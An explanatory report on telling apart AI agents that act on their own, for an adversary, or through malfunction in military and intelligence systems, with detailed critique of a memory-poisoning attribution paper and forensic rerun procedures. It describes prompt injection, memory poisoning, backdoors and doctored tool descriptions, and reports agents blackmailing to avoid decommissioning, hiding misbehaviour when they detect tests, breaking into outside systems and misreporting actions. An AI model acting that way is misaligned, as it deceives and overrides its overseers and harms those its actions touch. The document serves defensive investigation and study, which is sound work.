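# Telling whether an AI agent acted on its own or for an adversary in military and government systems

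## The explanations that have to be told apart

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. Armed forces and intelligence agencies run agents on their own networks and also have to defend those networks against agents run by others. When an agent does harm, for instance by copying classified files to an outside server or cancelling a week of fuel deliveries, the official in charge has to pick a response before anyone has a full account of what happened. The official can shut the agent down, search for an intruder, retaliate against a foreign government or ask that government for help. The sensible choice depends on what caused the agent to act.

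Security officials use the term "attribution" for establishing who or what is behind an act. In an ordinary computer intrusion, they can usually assume that some person wanted roughly what happened, and they try to find that person. They can't assume this when the intruder is an AI agent. A hostile party may have sent the agent or taken over one that belongs to the victim, or there may be no hostile party.

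### Setting a goal and carrying it out

Accounts of AI incidents often confuse who set the goal with who carried out the steps. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, assumes that agents, possibly from different companies, exchange messages, use tools and share memory for a person who supplied only a high-level objective. That person may never see a single command, but if they work for a foreign intelligence service, the operation still belongs to that service. A state can direct an attack while leaving nearly all of the work to a model. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had done this in the espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. A finding that an AI "acted autonomously" therefore shows who carried out the steps, but not who set the goal.

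The opposite confusion is also possible. A staff officer can approve each step an agent proposes even though the agent's goal came from a sentence that someone planted in an email.

Even when investigators know for certain which system acted, they may be wrong about why. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misalignment incidents, rates confidence in each separately. For an incident during training at OpenAI, involving a leaked access key and fabricated data, it gives high confidence that an autonomous agent was responsible and low confidence in any explanation of the cause. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own 2026 incidents, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, although nobody had ever doubted which system was responsible. In July the company described the incidents mainly as a failure of the test set-up, partly because the models had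 stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

### Five candidate explanations

A *directed agent* pursues a goal that a person, group or state gave it, however little they supervise its steps. A foreign navy might tell an agent to find out when a rival's submarines go in for maintenance, then leave it to work unsupervised for a week inside a shipyard contractor's network.

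A *subverted agent* belongs to one party but serves another because someone has tampered with its inputs, memory, training or software. Suppose an embassy uses an agent to summarise incoming mail, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward visa files to an outside address. If the agent follows them, it is serving the outsider who wrote them, even though its credentials are genuine and the embassy's own staff started it.

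An *uncontrolled agent* acts outside what anyone authorised, with no hostile party behind it. Many sources call this "rogue AI". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a military example: a model might quietly store login credentials, or set up lasting access to outside systems, to preserve its ability to act later. The cause usually suspected is misalignment, a model's pursuit of something other than what its developer or operator intended, which can arise without anyone meaning it to. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right, because it had learned the wrong goal and nothing in training had revealed the error.

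The word "uncontrolled" can describe an agent that exceeds its orders but that its owner can still switch off, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. At the extreme, it means loss of control, where the operators can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the system does. The Washington Times (2025) reported a warning about this extreme from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, which told US lawmakers that a very capable AI could come to count as an independent actor on the world stage.

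In an *ordinary malfunction* the system has the right goal and fails at it. CNAS's examples come from the Patriot air-defence missile. In 1991 an error in the timing software of a Patriot battery at Dhahran let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three. CNAS distinguishes malfunction from misalignment by what would happen if the system were more capable. A weak system would do better, but a misaligned one might only get better at hitting the wrong targets. The distinction is sound in principle, but an official in the middle of an incident has no improved version to compare. Some cases are also hard to classify. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) mentions a company whose agent wiped a live production database, which could have been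 a plain error or the agent overstepping its orders to finish a task.

The last explanation is a mixed one, in which a hostile party released the agent and then lost control of it, so the answer to "who set the goal?" changes over time. A government might send an agent against one port's cranes, lose contact with it, and watch it spread to hospitals in countries the government has no quarrel with. NotPetya, conventional malware that the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, is a partial precedent. It first struck Ukraine in 2017, then damaged companies around the world, including Russian ones. It is still unclear how much of that spread its makers intended.

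### Where outside direction can enter

To recognise a subverted agent, investigators need to know where an adversary could have got in. An agent consists of a model, its instructions, a memory, tools and the computers they run on, and an adversary could get in through any of these.

The model is a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data. That behaviour depends on as many as trillions of numerical parameters, so engineers cannot predict it by reading the code. Anyone involved in the training can leave a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately built models with backdoors. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors remained after further safety training.

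A model receives its operator's standing orders and its user's requests as text. It receives web pages, emails and captured documents the same way, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions from material they are only meant to read. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material so that the agent follows them as if they came from its operator.

Many agents also keep a memory, a store of records they consult in later sessions. Memory poisoning means planting false material there. It can take effect long after the intruder has gone, in a session where nothing else looks wrong.

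Tools are the programs an agent can use, such as a search engine, a mail account or a database of targets. Each comes with a short description of its purpose for the model to read, and *HANSARD* lists doctored descriptions as one way to take over an agent without tampering with the machines it runs on.

The remaining route for an adversary is to take control of those machines. Whoever controls them can rewrite the instructions before the model receives them, or replace the model, and may also control the evidence. *HANSARD* allows for a "colluding recorder", someone in charge of part of the logging system who can leave out, reorder or invent entries. Many agents also send their requests to an inference provider, a company that runs models for users on its own computers, so the owner often does not run all the machines and holds only part of the record.

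### Technical, political and legal attribution

Officials use "attribution" for three findings, and an inquiry can reach any of them without the others. Technical attribution establishes which model acted, on whose account and from which computers. This field is young for agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes itself as the first work to formalise the problem of tracing an agent to its owner. It treats the intent behind the harm as the main influence on how hard tracing is, because an adversary, unlike a careless owner, tries to break the trail.

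Political attribution is a government's decision about whom to blame. It draws on technical findings, secret intelligence, a judgment of who stood to gain, and what the government is prepared to do next. A government may blame a state on evidence it will not publish, or choose not to name a culprit even when it is sure who was responsible.

Legal attribution concerns who must answer for the act, whether an officer, a supplier or a state. When an army's own agent deletes the army's records, technical attribution may take an hour and political attribution hardly arises, but lawyers may argue for years over whether the commander who deployed the agent or the company that sold it is at fault. After an attack from abroad, the technical and political questions tend to be the harder ones. Investigators may struggle for months to identify the system, and ministers may have to decide whom to blame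 long before then.

### How far armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on agents

The United States has published the most explicit plans. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". Two of its seven lead projects involve agents. Agent Network covers agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it), and Enterprise Agents covers office work. The memorandum calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

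Agent Network went live in June. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. They do not select or strike targets on their own, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. This restricts what an agent may do with a weapon, but it gives less protection against a subverted agent that leaves the best option off the commander's list.

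Far more agents do routine work. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial AI models, and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. Earlier in the year, staff had already built 100,000 agents of their own. Officials also plan to put the leading models on the secret and top-secret networks. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page sponsored by Google, puts the number of custom agents above half a million, though Google supplies the tool used to make them. Most of these agents presumably draft memos and sort spreadsheets. But nobody can investigate an agent without knowing it exists, and a defence intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs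 is a major challenge.

The CIA is moving in the same direction. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's standards, and that officers would manage teams of agents within a decade. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reports that Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) reports that the director, John Ratcliffe, has since argued that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach.

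RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents, including both accidents and misuse, may become persistent. If so, an agency with thousands of agents will see many innocent failures, and investigators can mistake a hostile operation for one of them.

### What a wrong answer costs

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on a global cyberattack by AI agents, in which participants favoured "mutually incompatible" responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliation may deter a state that directed the agent. If the state had nothing to do with the attack, retaliation starts a conflict over a software fault and loses any help that state might have given in containing an agent that nobody controls. A victim that treats a state's operation as an accident repairs the damage but leaves the operator free to try again.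 In the mixed case, where a state sent the agent but lost control of it, the government may truthfully reply that it cannot call the agent off, and the victim may take the reply for defiance.

Mistakes about a government's own agents cause damage that is harder to notice. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, compares an agent inside an intelligence agency to a trusted insider. If a model just gives a wrong answer, the developer can patch the model. If the agent has been shaping finished analysis in ways the agency never authorised, the agency also has to find out which judgments it distorted and which decisions relied on them. An agency that concludes too early that the agent malfunctioned will apply the patch and never review those earlier judgments and decisions.

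Experiments with memory poisoning show how easily that can happen. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) tested an existing method, which uses logs to find the source of a failure, on 64 cases in which a planted memory record had caused an agent to do harm. The method identified the model as the source in all 64. The logs held a forbidden output, no security alerts and a planted record that read like legitimate policy, so a misaligned model looked like the best explanation. An owner who acted on that finding would retrain or replace the model but leave the planted record in place, and the new model would read it too.

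## Why an agent's behaviour does not show who directed it

In most incidents the first evidence is the agent's own behaviour: the files it opened, the messages it sent and the logs that recorded both. It is tempting to read a motive straight from them. There is a short argument that nobody can:

1. An agent that an outsider has subverted and an agent that is merely misaligned can take the same actions.
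2. The logs of those actions can be identical.
3. So nobody can tell the two agents apart from the logs alone.

If an agent acting on its own and an agent directed by an adversary would leave identical logs, reading those logs should not change an investigator's opinion about which explanation is right. It is fairly easy to show that the two agents' actions can match, but harder to show that their logs can, because a good log records much more than actions.

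### The same actions from different causes

The think tank CNAS treats compromise by an adversary and misalignment as separate problems that overlap. Many of the same tools detect and mitigate both, and a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. In one of CNAS's examples, a misaligned model quietly stores login credentials, which human intruders also do soon after breaking in.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers placed leading models in simulated companies, where the models could read staff email and send their own. In one scenario, models that faced decommissioning came across an executive's extramarital affair and regularly used it for blackmail, though no outsider had asked them to. A counterintelligence officer who saw only the emails would recognise an old technique of hostile intelligence services and start looking for a hostile service.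 CNAS notes that some critics found the scenarios unrealistic, and that researchers have so far seen milder misalignment in deployed systems than in experiments. Both points affect how often officials will face the problem, but if even one such case is possible, an agent's behaviour alone does not show who directed it.

Signs of concealment don't show who directed an agent either. CNAS cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 on conversations typical of real use, in which the model's output to users sometimes contradicted its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. For instance, it invented citations and reported actions it had not performed. In intelligence work, an agent that hides something from an analyst may be following orders, because it has to withhold material from users who lack the right clearance and sometimes has to deceive for operational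 security.

CNAS separates misalignment from compromise in that misalignment needs no adversary and may get worse as models become more capable. These differences matter for policy but give an official little to look for during an incident. Unlike misalignment, a compromise should have an entry point, such as a doctored document or a stolen password. But a careful intruder would try to hide the entry point, so failing to find one does not rule out a compromise.

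The two causes can also combine. CNAS expects hidden misalignment to surface more often in conflict, where conditions are unfamiliar and adversaries are trying to disrupt AI systems. Suppose an enemy feeds false readings to a logistics agent's sensors, hoping only to slow it down, and the strange data triggers a fault that its developers never found. The agent then sends fuel to the wrong front. The enemy helped cause this without intending it or knowing it could happen. Asking whether the agent was subverted or misaligned would wrongly assume that only one can be true, when both the enemy's interference and the agent's own fault contributed.

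An agent acting on its own and an agent directed by an adversary can take the same actions, but those actions may be more likely under one explanation than the other. If an agent copies only the maintenance schedules of a single class of submarine, a foreign navy is a better guess than a training fault. That inference depends on knowing who wants submarine schedules, and logs of the agent's behaviour don't contain that information.

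### Three paths to the same violation

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case that an agent's logs can look the same whether it acted on its own or for an adversary. It starts with an imagined company whose agents keep putting customer identifiers into board reports, in breach of company rules and data protection law. Retraining the model seems to work, but the violation returns one reporting cycle later, because the cause is a false policy document that someone placed in the agents' shared memory three months earlier.

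Ahad and colleagues distinguish three paths by which agents come to do something like this:

| Path | Where the fault lies | Does an audit of the model find it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | The model's parameters, through training | Yes | Retrain the model |
| Secret collusion | A hidden channel between agents | Yes | Monitor the channels |
| Induced misalignment | Shared memory, through poisoning | No | Audit the memory |

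The name "induced misalignment" is slightly misleading, since the model on this path is working properly when it follows what looks like company policy. Among the five candidate explanations, this case is a subverted agent.

The table sorts faults by where they lie, not by who is responsible for them. A backdoor and accidental misalignment both lie in the model's parameters, but somebody put the backdoor there on purpose. An audit that correctly traces a fault to the model therefore does not rule out an adversary. A false record in memory does not prove that an outsider wrote it either, since a clerk may have uploaded a badly drafted policy in good faith. An agent can also produce the misleading text itself. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a September report by OpenAI on "self-generated prompt injections" in the summaries that agents write to condense their earlier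 work.

### What the theorem proves

According to the paper's first theorem, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced session logs identical to any series from agents whose shared memory holds a planted record. Ahad and colleagues conclude that no "model-layer" audit can tell the two cases apart. They count red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), analysis of the model's internal activity, and retraining as model-layer audits.

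The proof compares two systems of three agents each. In the first, the models are sound, but the planted record in memory leads the agents to break a rule at some rate. In the second, someone has trained the models to break the same rule at the same rate, and the memory contains harmless filler in place of the planted record. The agents' search function ranks the filler in the same position as the record. Both systems retrieve the same number of documents in the same order, break the rule equally often and trigger no alerts from the security filters, so an auditor who looks only at these measures cannot tell them apart.

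There is a gap in this reasoning. Ahad and colleagues define a session log as the text each agent retrieved, each agent's output, the combined report and the filters' verdicts. The retrieved text differs between the two systems, because one log contains a policy telling agents to include the identifier and the other contains filler. According to the proof, no field in the log marks the planted record as different, since it reads like ordinary policy and no filter flagged it. That is true of the log's labels, but anyone who read the two logs side by side would notice the difference in the retrieved text.

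The theorem therefore holds for a log that records less than the one it defines. It applies when an auditor checks actions and alerts but not the text the agents read, or when the organisation never stored the retrieved text. It would also hold if the clean memory contained a genuine policy with the same wording, which a misaligned agent followed as a pretext. That would be a coincidence, though perhaps not a very unlikely one in an organisation with thousands of overlapping policies. With a fuller log, the investigator at least has a particular document to ask about.

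The claim about red-teaming also goes further than the proof, which deals only with how often each system breaks the rule. Suppose engineers take the model out of the system and test it without any shared memory. A model trained to break the rule should go on breaking it, while a sound model that was following a planted record should stop. If the model follows the rule in this test, that is some evidence that it is sound. This evidence is weaker than it used to be, because models increasingly recognise tests, and a misaligned model that recognises one can behave well during it. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's misalignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more.

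The theorem applies to auditing the model and reading its logs. It doesn't rule out experiments on the memory, such as removing stored records one at a time and rerunning the agents. Ahad and colleagues themselves propose this method and report good results with it.

### The test on 64 failures

The paper's experiments used a version of the imagined company. One agent retrieved governance policies, another summarised them, and a third wrote the final report. The agents' shared memory held 90 ordinary documents, and the researchers added one planted document at a time. Some planted documents concerned financial records and others patients' records. Each led the agents to include an identifier that the rules prohibit.

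The planted documents worked on all five models tested, which came from different developers. The share of outputs that broke the rule rose by between 51 and 69 percentage points on average. In a longer run with 14 of the more effective documents, a measure of how closely the agents followed the rules fell to 19 percent of its starting level by the fifth session. It was at the same level in the twentieth session, although nobody had altered the memory in between.

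Ahad and colleagues then took 64 cases in which they knew that a planted document had caused the harm. They asked three existing methods, drawn from a 2025 benchmark called Who&When, to find the cause:

- The "log-counterfactual" method blamed the model in all 64 cases, the result already mentioned in connection with the cost of wrong answers.
- The "log-correlation" method blamed memory in 32 cases and the model in 32, for an accuracy of 0.500.
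- The "chain-of-thought attention" method returned the label "memory_ambiguous" in all 64, which the researchers scored as an accuracy of zero.

The paper's abstract says that in all 64 failures the attribution system "confidently blamed the model". Only the log-counterfactual method blamed the model, and the reported results include no measure of confidence. It is strange to count the label "memory_ambiguous" as blaming the model, since it identifies memory as a possible cause. Ahad and colleagues reply, in effect, that an organisation given such an unclear answer would fall back on retraining. That may be a fair guess, but they did not test it, and a competent investigator who received that label 64 times might well inspect the memory.

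The paper also does not list the verdicts each method could return, so a reader has to infer them from the results. If the log-counterfactual method could not return "memory" at all, the test's design guaranteed its score of zero.

The comparison with ordinary failures is weaker still. Ahad and colleagues compare the log-correlation method's score of 0.500 with a baseline of 0.535 and infer that memory attacks are harder to attribute than ordinary misbehaviour. The baseline comes from the original benchmark, where the task was different: to identify which agent caused a failure and when. Even if the tasks were the same, the difference would be only about two correct answers out of 64 (32 against about 34), which is well within chance. Choosing between "memory" and "model" at random would also give an even split.

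The paper reports a p-value of 5.21 × 10⁻²² for the log-counterfactual method. This is 0.465⁶⁴, the probability that a method with a 53.5 percent chance of being right in each case would be wrong in all 64. The calculation treats the cases as independent, but they all involve the same kind of attack on the same kind of system, so a method that misses this kind of attack would fail every time. The p-value is so small mostly because the researchers tested many similar cases.

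The study was also limited because memory was the true cause in every case. A method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100 percent. The study included no agents that really were misaligned, so it could not show whether the methods can tell subversion from misalignment.

The findings that hold up are narrower than the paper's abstract suggests, but they are still useful to an investigator. One published method identified the wrong component every time, and none of the three methods reliably identified the right one.

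In 59 of the 65 cases in the experiments, the agent's chain of thought cited the planted document as its authority before the agent broke the rule. This counts against the paper's more pessimistic claims, because if the agency keeps that reasoning, someone who reads it will find the document that caused the harm named there. In the other six cases the agent complied without mentioning the document, so reading the reasoning would not always be enough.

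An investigator could find the document and show that it caused the violation, yet not know whether a foreign service, a resentful employee or a careless one had put it there. The shared memory in these experiments kept no record of where each document came from, which Ahad and colleagues describe as the default in several popular tools for building agents. Once a document was in the shared memory, the agents treated it like any other company policy.

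### Why an operator might cut contact

Evidence can fit several explanations even when no one has tried to obscure it. A state that directs an agent can also deliberately leave little evidence.

Investigators of ordinary intrusions learn a lot from how operators communicate with their malicious software. Commands have to travel through servers that someone had to rent. Operators keep office hours, make typing errors in their own language and reuse passwords. They risk leaving another trace every time they log in to correct a mistake or replace a server that defenders have shut down.

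Conventional malware needs this contact because it can't make many decisions for itself. Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, was one exception. It could work on machines with no internet connection, but only because its makers had written the target and the sequence of attack into it beforehand. An agent can work out such details after it arrives, so its operator can give it a goal and then stay silent for weeks while it adapts to what it finds.

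An operator who doesn't communicate with an agent can't correct it if it has misunderstood its goal or call it off if the politics change, and is more likely to lose control of it altogether. Spying, unlike sabotage, also requires getting the collected material back to the operator. A large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs specialised chips, so it is difficult to hide inside a victim's network. An agent that depends on such a model will usually have to communicate with computers elsewhere, which someone has either paid for or broken into. This makes it harder for an operator to avoid leaving a trail than to avoid contacting the agent.

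Even so, the incentive makes it less safe to infer that an agent acted alone when investigators find no messages from a human operator, though officials will want to infer this. Such messages are good evidence that somebody directed the agent, but investigators learn much less from finding none, because they would expect that both from an uncontrolled agent and from a directed one with a cautious owner. The more readily governments accept a lack of messages as a sign that an agent acted alone, the more a hostile state gains by sending none.

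A subverted agent may have had no contact with the adversary for investigators to find. In Ahad and colleagues' experiments, the person who planted the document needed only permission to upload files, and the victim's own agents then carried out the rest of the attack.

### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

Even after an inquiry establishes what happened, officials still have to decide what counts as the cause, and people seem to make that judgment differently when one of the parties is an AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which an AI system and its user both contributed to the hacking of a fictional bank, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses,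 how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The ratings were separate, so a high score for one party did not require a low score for the other.

In the opening study, with 50 participants, the user asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided for itself to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the losses and the user 42. The next study varied how much the AI decided, with a little over 50 people reading each version:

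| What the person and the AI decided | Causal rating of the person | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person asked for money and told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| The person asked for money; the AI chose to hack the bank | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Carro and Lagnado found that the ratings changed a great deal when the AI, rather than the person, chose the method. The ratings changed little more when the AI also chose the aim, and that difference was not significant. This is a problem for anyone investigating an agent, because they most need to establish who set its goal.

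When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the orders and a person did the hacking, participants judged the person more harshly than the AI for the same conduct. They gave a causal rating of 84 to a person who hacked the bank on detailed instructions from an AI, and 62 to an AI that did so on a person's instructions. They gave 56 to an AI that issued the detailed instructions, and 82 to a person who did. Participants tended to hold the person responsible when both parties meant to do harm, and the AI responsible when it had turned an innocent request into a crime, so they did not blame the AI by default.

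The judgments also depended on who else appeared in the story. In one study the researchers added a developer who had not done proper security tests. In the version where the AI chose the method, the user's causal rating was 38, down from 51 without the developer. The new story also made the user look worse, because he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. The AI's rating hardly changed. In another study the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user did nothing different, but his rating fell to 25, about half what it had been.

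This suggests that the way government staff write up an incident can affect whom ministers blame. A technical briefing that lists the model, the tools, the supplier and the hosting company may make the person who gave the order look less important, even if the briefing is accurate. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were members of the public judging a bank robbery, and a trained intelligence official with a legal adviser may do better. The stories also stated as fact who had done what, so the studies measured how people assign cause once they know the facts, not how well they work out the facts.

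The studies also leave out the most relevant case, in which a person sets a hostile goal and lets the AI decide how to reach it. A state would probably use an agent this way. In the versions where the user wanted the bank hacked, he told the AI to do it, and in those where the AI chose the method, he had asked for nothing illegal. Based on the results, the hostile intention should lead people to blame the state more, but the agent's freedom to choose its methods should lead them to blame the machine more.

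## Examining a system one owns

An agency whose own agent has misbehaved can rerun the episode and change one thing at a time, which the victim of an unknown outside agent can't do. A subverted agent and a misaligned one may leave matching logs, but they should behave differently when investigators rerun the episode without the document, instruction or tool that might have caused the harm.

Investigators should secure the evidence first, because some of it disappears within minutes. They should then test what the agent read, and turn to the model last, because it is harder to examine and the agency may not possess it.

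### Stopping the agent and preserving the evidence

Administrators first need to stop the agent from acting while preserving its state. They can revoke its passwords and access keys, block its network connections, and then suspend the machine it runs on. Shutting the machine down would be a mistake because the text the model was working from may exist only in temporary memory. Asking the agent to explain itself would also be a mistake because its answer may be added to its stored records. In the system that Ahad and colleagues built to study memory poisoning, each session's outputs went back into the shared memory, so every further session changed the evidence.

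Suspending the agent occasionally provides a clue. If someone keeps using the agent's credentials after it stops, an intruder probably has them, which suggests subversion. Resistance to suspension doesn't show whether the agent acted on its own, because it could be misaligned or could be following an adversary's instruction to keep running.

Investigators then copy everything they will need to repeat the episode:

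- *The model version and its settings.* Suppliers replace models often, so the model in use during the inquiry may not be the one that acted.
- *The instructions, exactly as the model received them.* Anyone who controlled the machine could have changed them after the operator wrote them.
- *The whole memory*, with the date and author of each record if the system keeps them.
- *The tool records*: the description of each tool, every request the agent made and every reply.
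- *The network logs*, preferably from separate machines. An intruder who edited the agent's own logs may not have reached these, and a connection that appears in only one set suggests tampering or a logging fault.

Staff who depend on the agent have to wait until the copies are complete before they reset, update or retrain it, though they will want to do so straight away.

### Reconstructing what the agent read

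Investigators next list every text that reached the model before the harmful act, including emails, web pages, tool replies and stored records, and look for one that called for the act. The quickest place to check is the agent's chain of thought, which usually included a reference to the planted document in Ahad and colleagues' experiments. If the log omits the text of the records the agent retrieved, investigators can rerun the agent's search queries on the preserved memory to see which records come up.

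An outside instruction that matches what the agent did points to subversion. Misalignment becomes more likely if nothing the agent read called for the act and its reasoning describes an aim of its own. If the act matches a badly worded policy from the agency's own staff, that points to neither. If the record of what the agent read has gaps, investigators can't use it to decide between these explanations, because the missing text could have caused the act.

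Security filters may miss planted text. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, a filter trained to recognise poisoned memory passed the planted documents at all 508 checks. The range of queries that retrieve a document may be a better clue. To influence all three agents in the test system, a planted document had to match three different kinds of query, while the ordinary documents matched one at most. This difference separated 18 planted documents from eight ordinary ones without error. Eight is a small sample, though, and a real agency's general security policy might also come up in every search. The researchers concede that an attacker could also split the instruction among several documents that each match a narrower range of queries.

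Knowing where each record came from would help more. The researchers tested a provenance label that the system attaches to any document uploaded from outside and stores with it. An earlier defence, FIDES, tracked origins only within a session. It lost the label in 101 of 110 test cases when the next session began, and the attack worked in all 101. With the stored label, the system could strip commands out of outside documents before the agents read them, which blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

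The blocking was less reliable in a separate set of 55 demonstrations. Two of the models still disclosed identifiers from health records in 15 of 16 cases, apparently because they had learned to do so from earlier clinical text. The label, which an investigator needs more than the blocking, remained in all 55 demonstrations.

An "external" label shows how a record arrived but not why. A planted record is not necessarily the work of a foreign state. Ahad and colleagues report that Microsoft's security staff counted 31 companies that had planted material in AI assistants' memory within 60 days. The absence of the label is even weaker evidence, because when an agent summarises an outside document, the system stores the summary as internal, and an adversary's instruction in the document can survive in the summary.

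### Rerunning the episode with one element removed

Once investigators have a suspicious text, they need to find out whether it affected what the agent did. They set up a copy of the system in a sealed environment, with simulated tools so that it can do no further harm, and rerun the episode with one element removed. If the agent no longer takes the harmful action, that element was necessary for it.

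Ahad and colleagues' version for stored records, Counterfactual Composition Testing, works as follows:

1. Run the agents three times with the full memory. If the harm occurs in fewer than two runs, stop, because there is no stable behaviour to explain.
2. Rank the records by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the top record and run the agents three more times. If the harm now occurs in fewer than two runs, name that record as the cause.
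4. Otherwise put the record back and try the next one.

Suppose an army's logistics agent has been emailing its fuel delivery schedule to an outside address. Its memory holds four records, listed here from most to least often retrieved: (A) convoy rules, (B) a policy on sharing schedules with a contractor, (C) a list of depots and (D) a holiday calendar.

| Memory | Runs in which the agent sent the schedule | Result |
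|---|---|---|
| All four records | 3 of 3 | The harm is reproducible |
| Without A | 2 of 3 | The harm continues; restore A |
| Without B | 0 of 3 | The harm stops; name B |

The procedure ends there without testing C or D. A careful investigator would also put B back and check that the agent starts sending the schedule again.

The run without A in which the agent didn't send the schedule shows why three runs may be too few. Suppose the agent sends it 80 percent of the time when B is in memory. The chance that it sends the schedule in at most one of three runs, so that A is wrongly blamed, is 0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.104. If ten records that had no effect ranked above B, the chance of wrongly blaming one of them would be 1 − 0.896¹⁰, or about 67 percent. Fifteen runs per record would reduce that chance to about 4 percent.

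Ahad and colleagues tried the method on 25 attacks and 14 harmless cases. The harm recurred in 24 of the attacks, and the method found the planted record in 21 of those, or 87.5 percent. It raised no false alarms in the harmless cases, but with only 14 of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost one in five. These figures come from the sixth run, which the researchers describe as the first to meet all their criteria. They had changed the set-up between runs, once by replacing a planted document. Two of the earlier runs produced a false alarm, and the share of all 25 attacks solved varied between 76 and 84 percent.

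In three of the four attacks the method failed to solve, one model kept disclosing patient identifiers after the planted document was removed. An investigator who saw this would be inclined to blame the model and might stop looking for an intruder. An attacker could deliberately produce the same result by planting two documents that can each cause the disclosure, because removing only one would not stop it. Testing every combination of records is impractical because the number of combinations doubles with each added record. Clearing the whole memory first is easier. If the harm stops, the investigator can restore the records in batches until it returns.

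Investigators can treat instructions, tool descriptions and incoming emails in the same way. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes as a general rule that behaviour probably comes from the model if it persists when prompts, roles and rules change, and from the context if it changes with them.

A backdoor is an exception to this rule because it is in the model, yet removing the text that contains its trigger stops the harm. Investigators can check for a backdoor by giving the same text to an unrelated model, since a trigger should work only on a model whose training included it. The planted documents in the memory study, by contrast, worked on models from five developers, because any model that follows policies would follow them.

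If the harm depends on one outside document and unrelated models also follow its instructions, subversion through that document is the best explanation. If the harm continues with an empty memory, plain instructions and different tools, the fault is in the model, and the leading explanations are misalignment and a backdoor whose trigger is still in the task. If the harm never recurs, the test is inconclusive.

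### Recognising the cause from the agent's actions

Software that could recognise the cause from a record of what the agent did would be faster than rerunning an episode hundreds of times. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, February 2026) introduced MisActBench, a benchmark that tests something close to this. It contains 558 episodes in which an agent operates a computer. Annotators labelled 2,264 steps, of which 1,000 departed from what the user wanted. In 562 of these, the agent was obeying malicious instructions on the screen. In 210 it did harm through its own error, and in 228 it did something harmless but irrelevant.

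The researchers collected the attacks by running several agents on existing security tests, with instructions hidden in places such as web pages and pop-ups, and keeping the episodes where the attack worked. Harmful errors without an attacker were too rare to collect this way, so the researchers created them. A language model picked an unwanted goal, such as deleting a particular file, and a point in a normal episode where an agent could plausibly drift towards it. They had an agent carry out that goal separately and inserted its actions into the episode. Three annotators then labelled each step, and their labels agreed closely.

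The best version of the researchers' own detector, DeAction, caught 77 percent of the unwanted actions, and 90 percent of its alarms were correct. Two older detectors running on the same model caught nearly as many, but only 61 and 56 percent of their alarms were correct. The researchers also asked DeAction to name the type of each unwanted action it had caught:

| True type of action | Share caught | Share of those caught that it classified correctly | Share correct when it named this type |
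|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying malicious instructions | 90% | 71% | 96% |
| Harmful error of the agent's own | 74% | 49% | 41% |
| Irrelevant action of the agent's own | 68% | 90% | 56% |

The detector is therefore much better at finding a deviation than at identifying its cause. It was almost always right when it attributed an action to outside instructions, but often wrong when it attributed one to the agent. Combining these rates with the number of actions of each type shows that about a third of the actions it attributed to the agent came from an attacker's instructions. A verdict of outside instructions is good evidence of subversion, but a verdict of internal error does not justify ending the search for an intruder.

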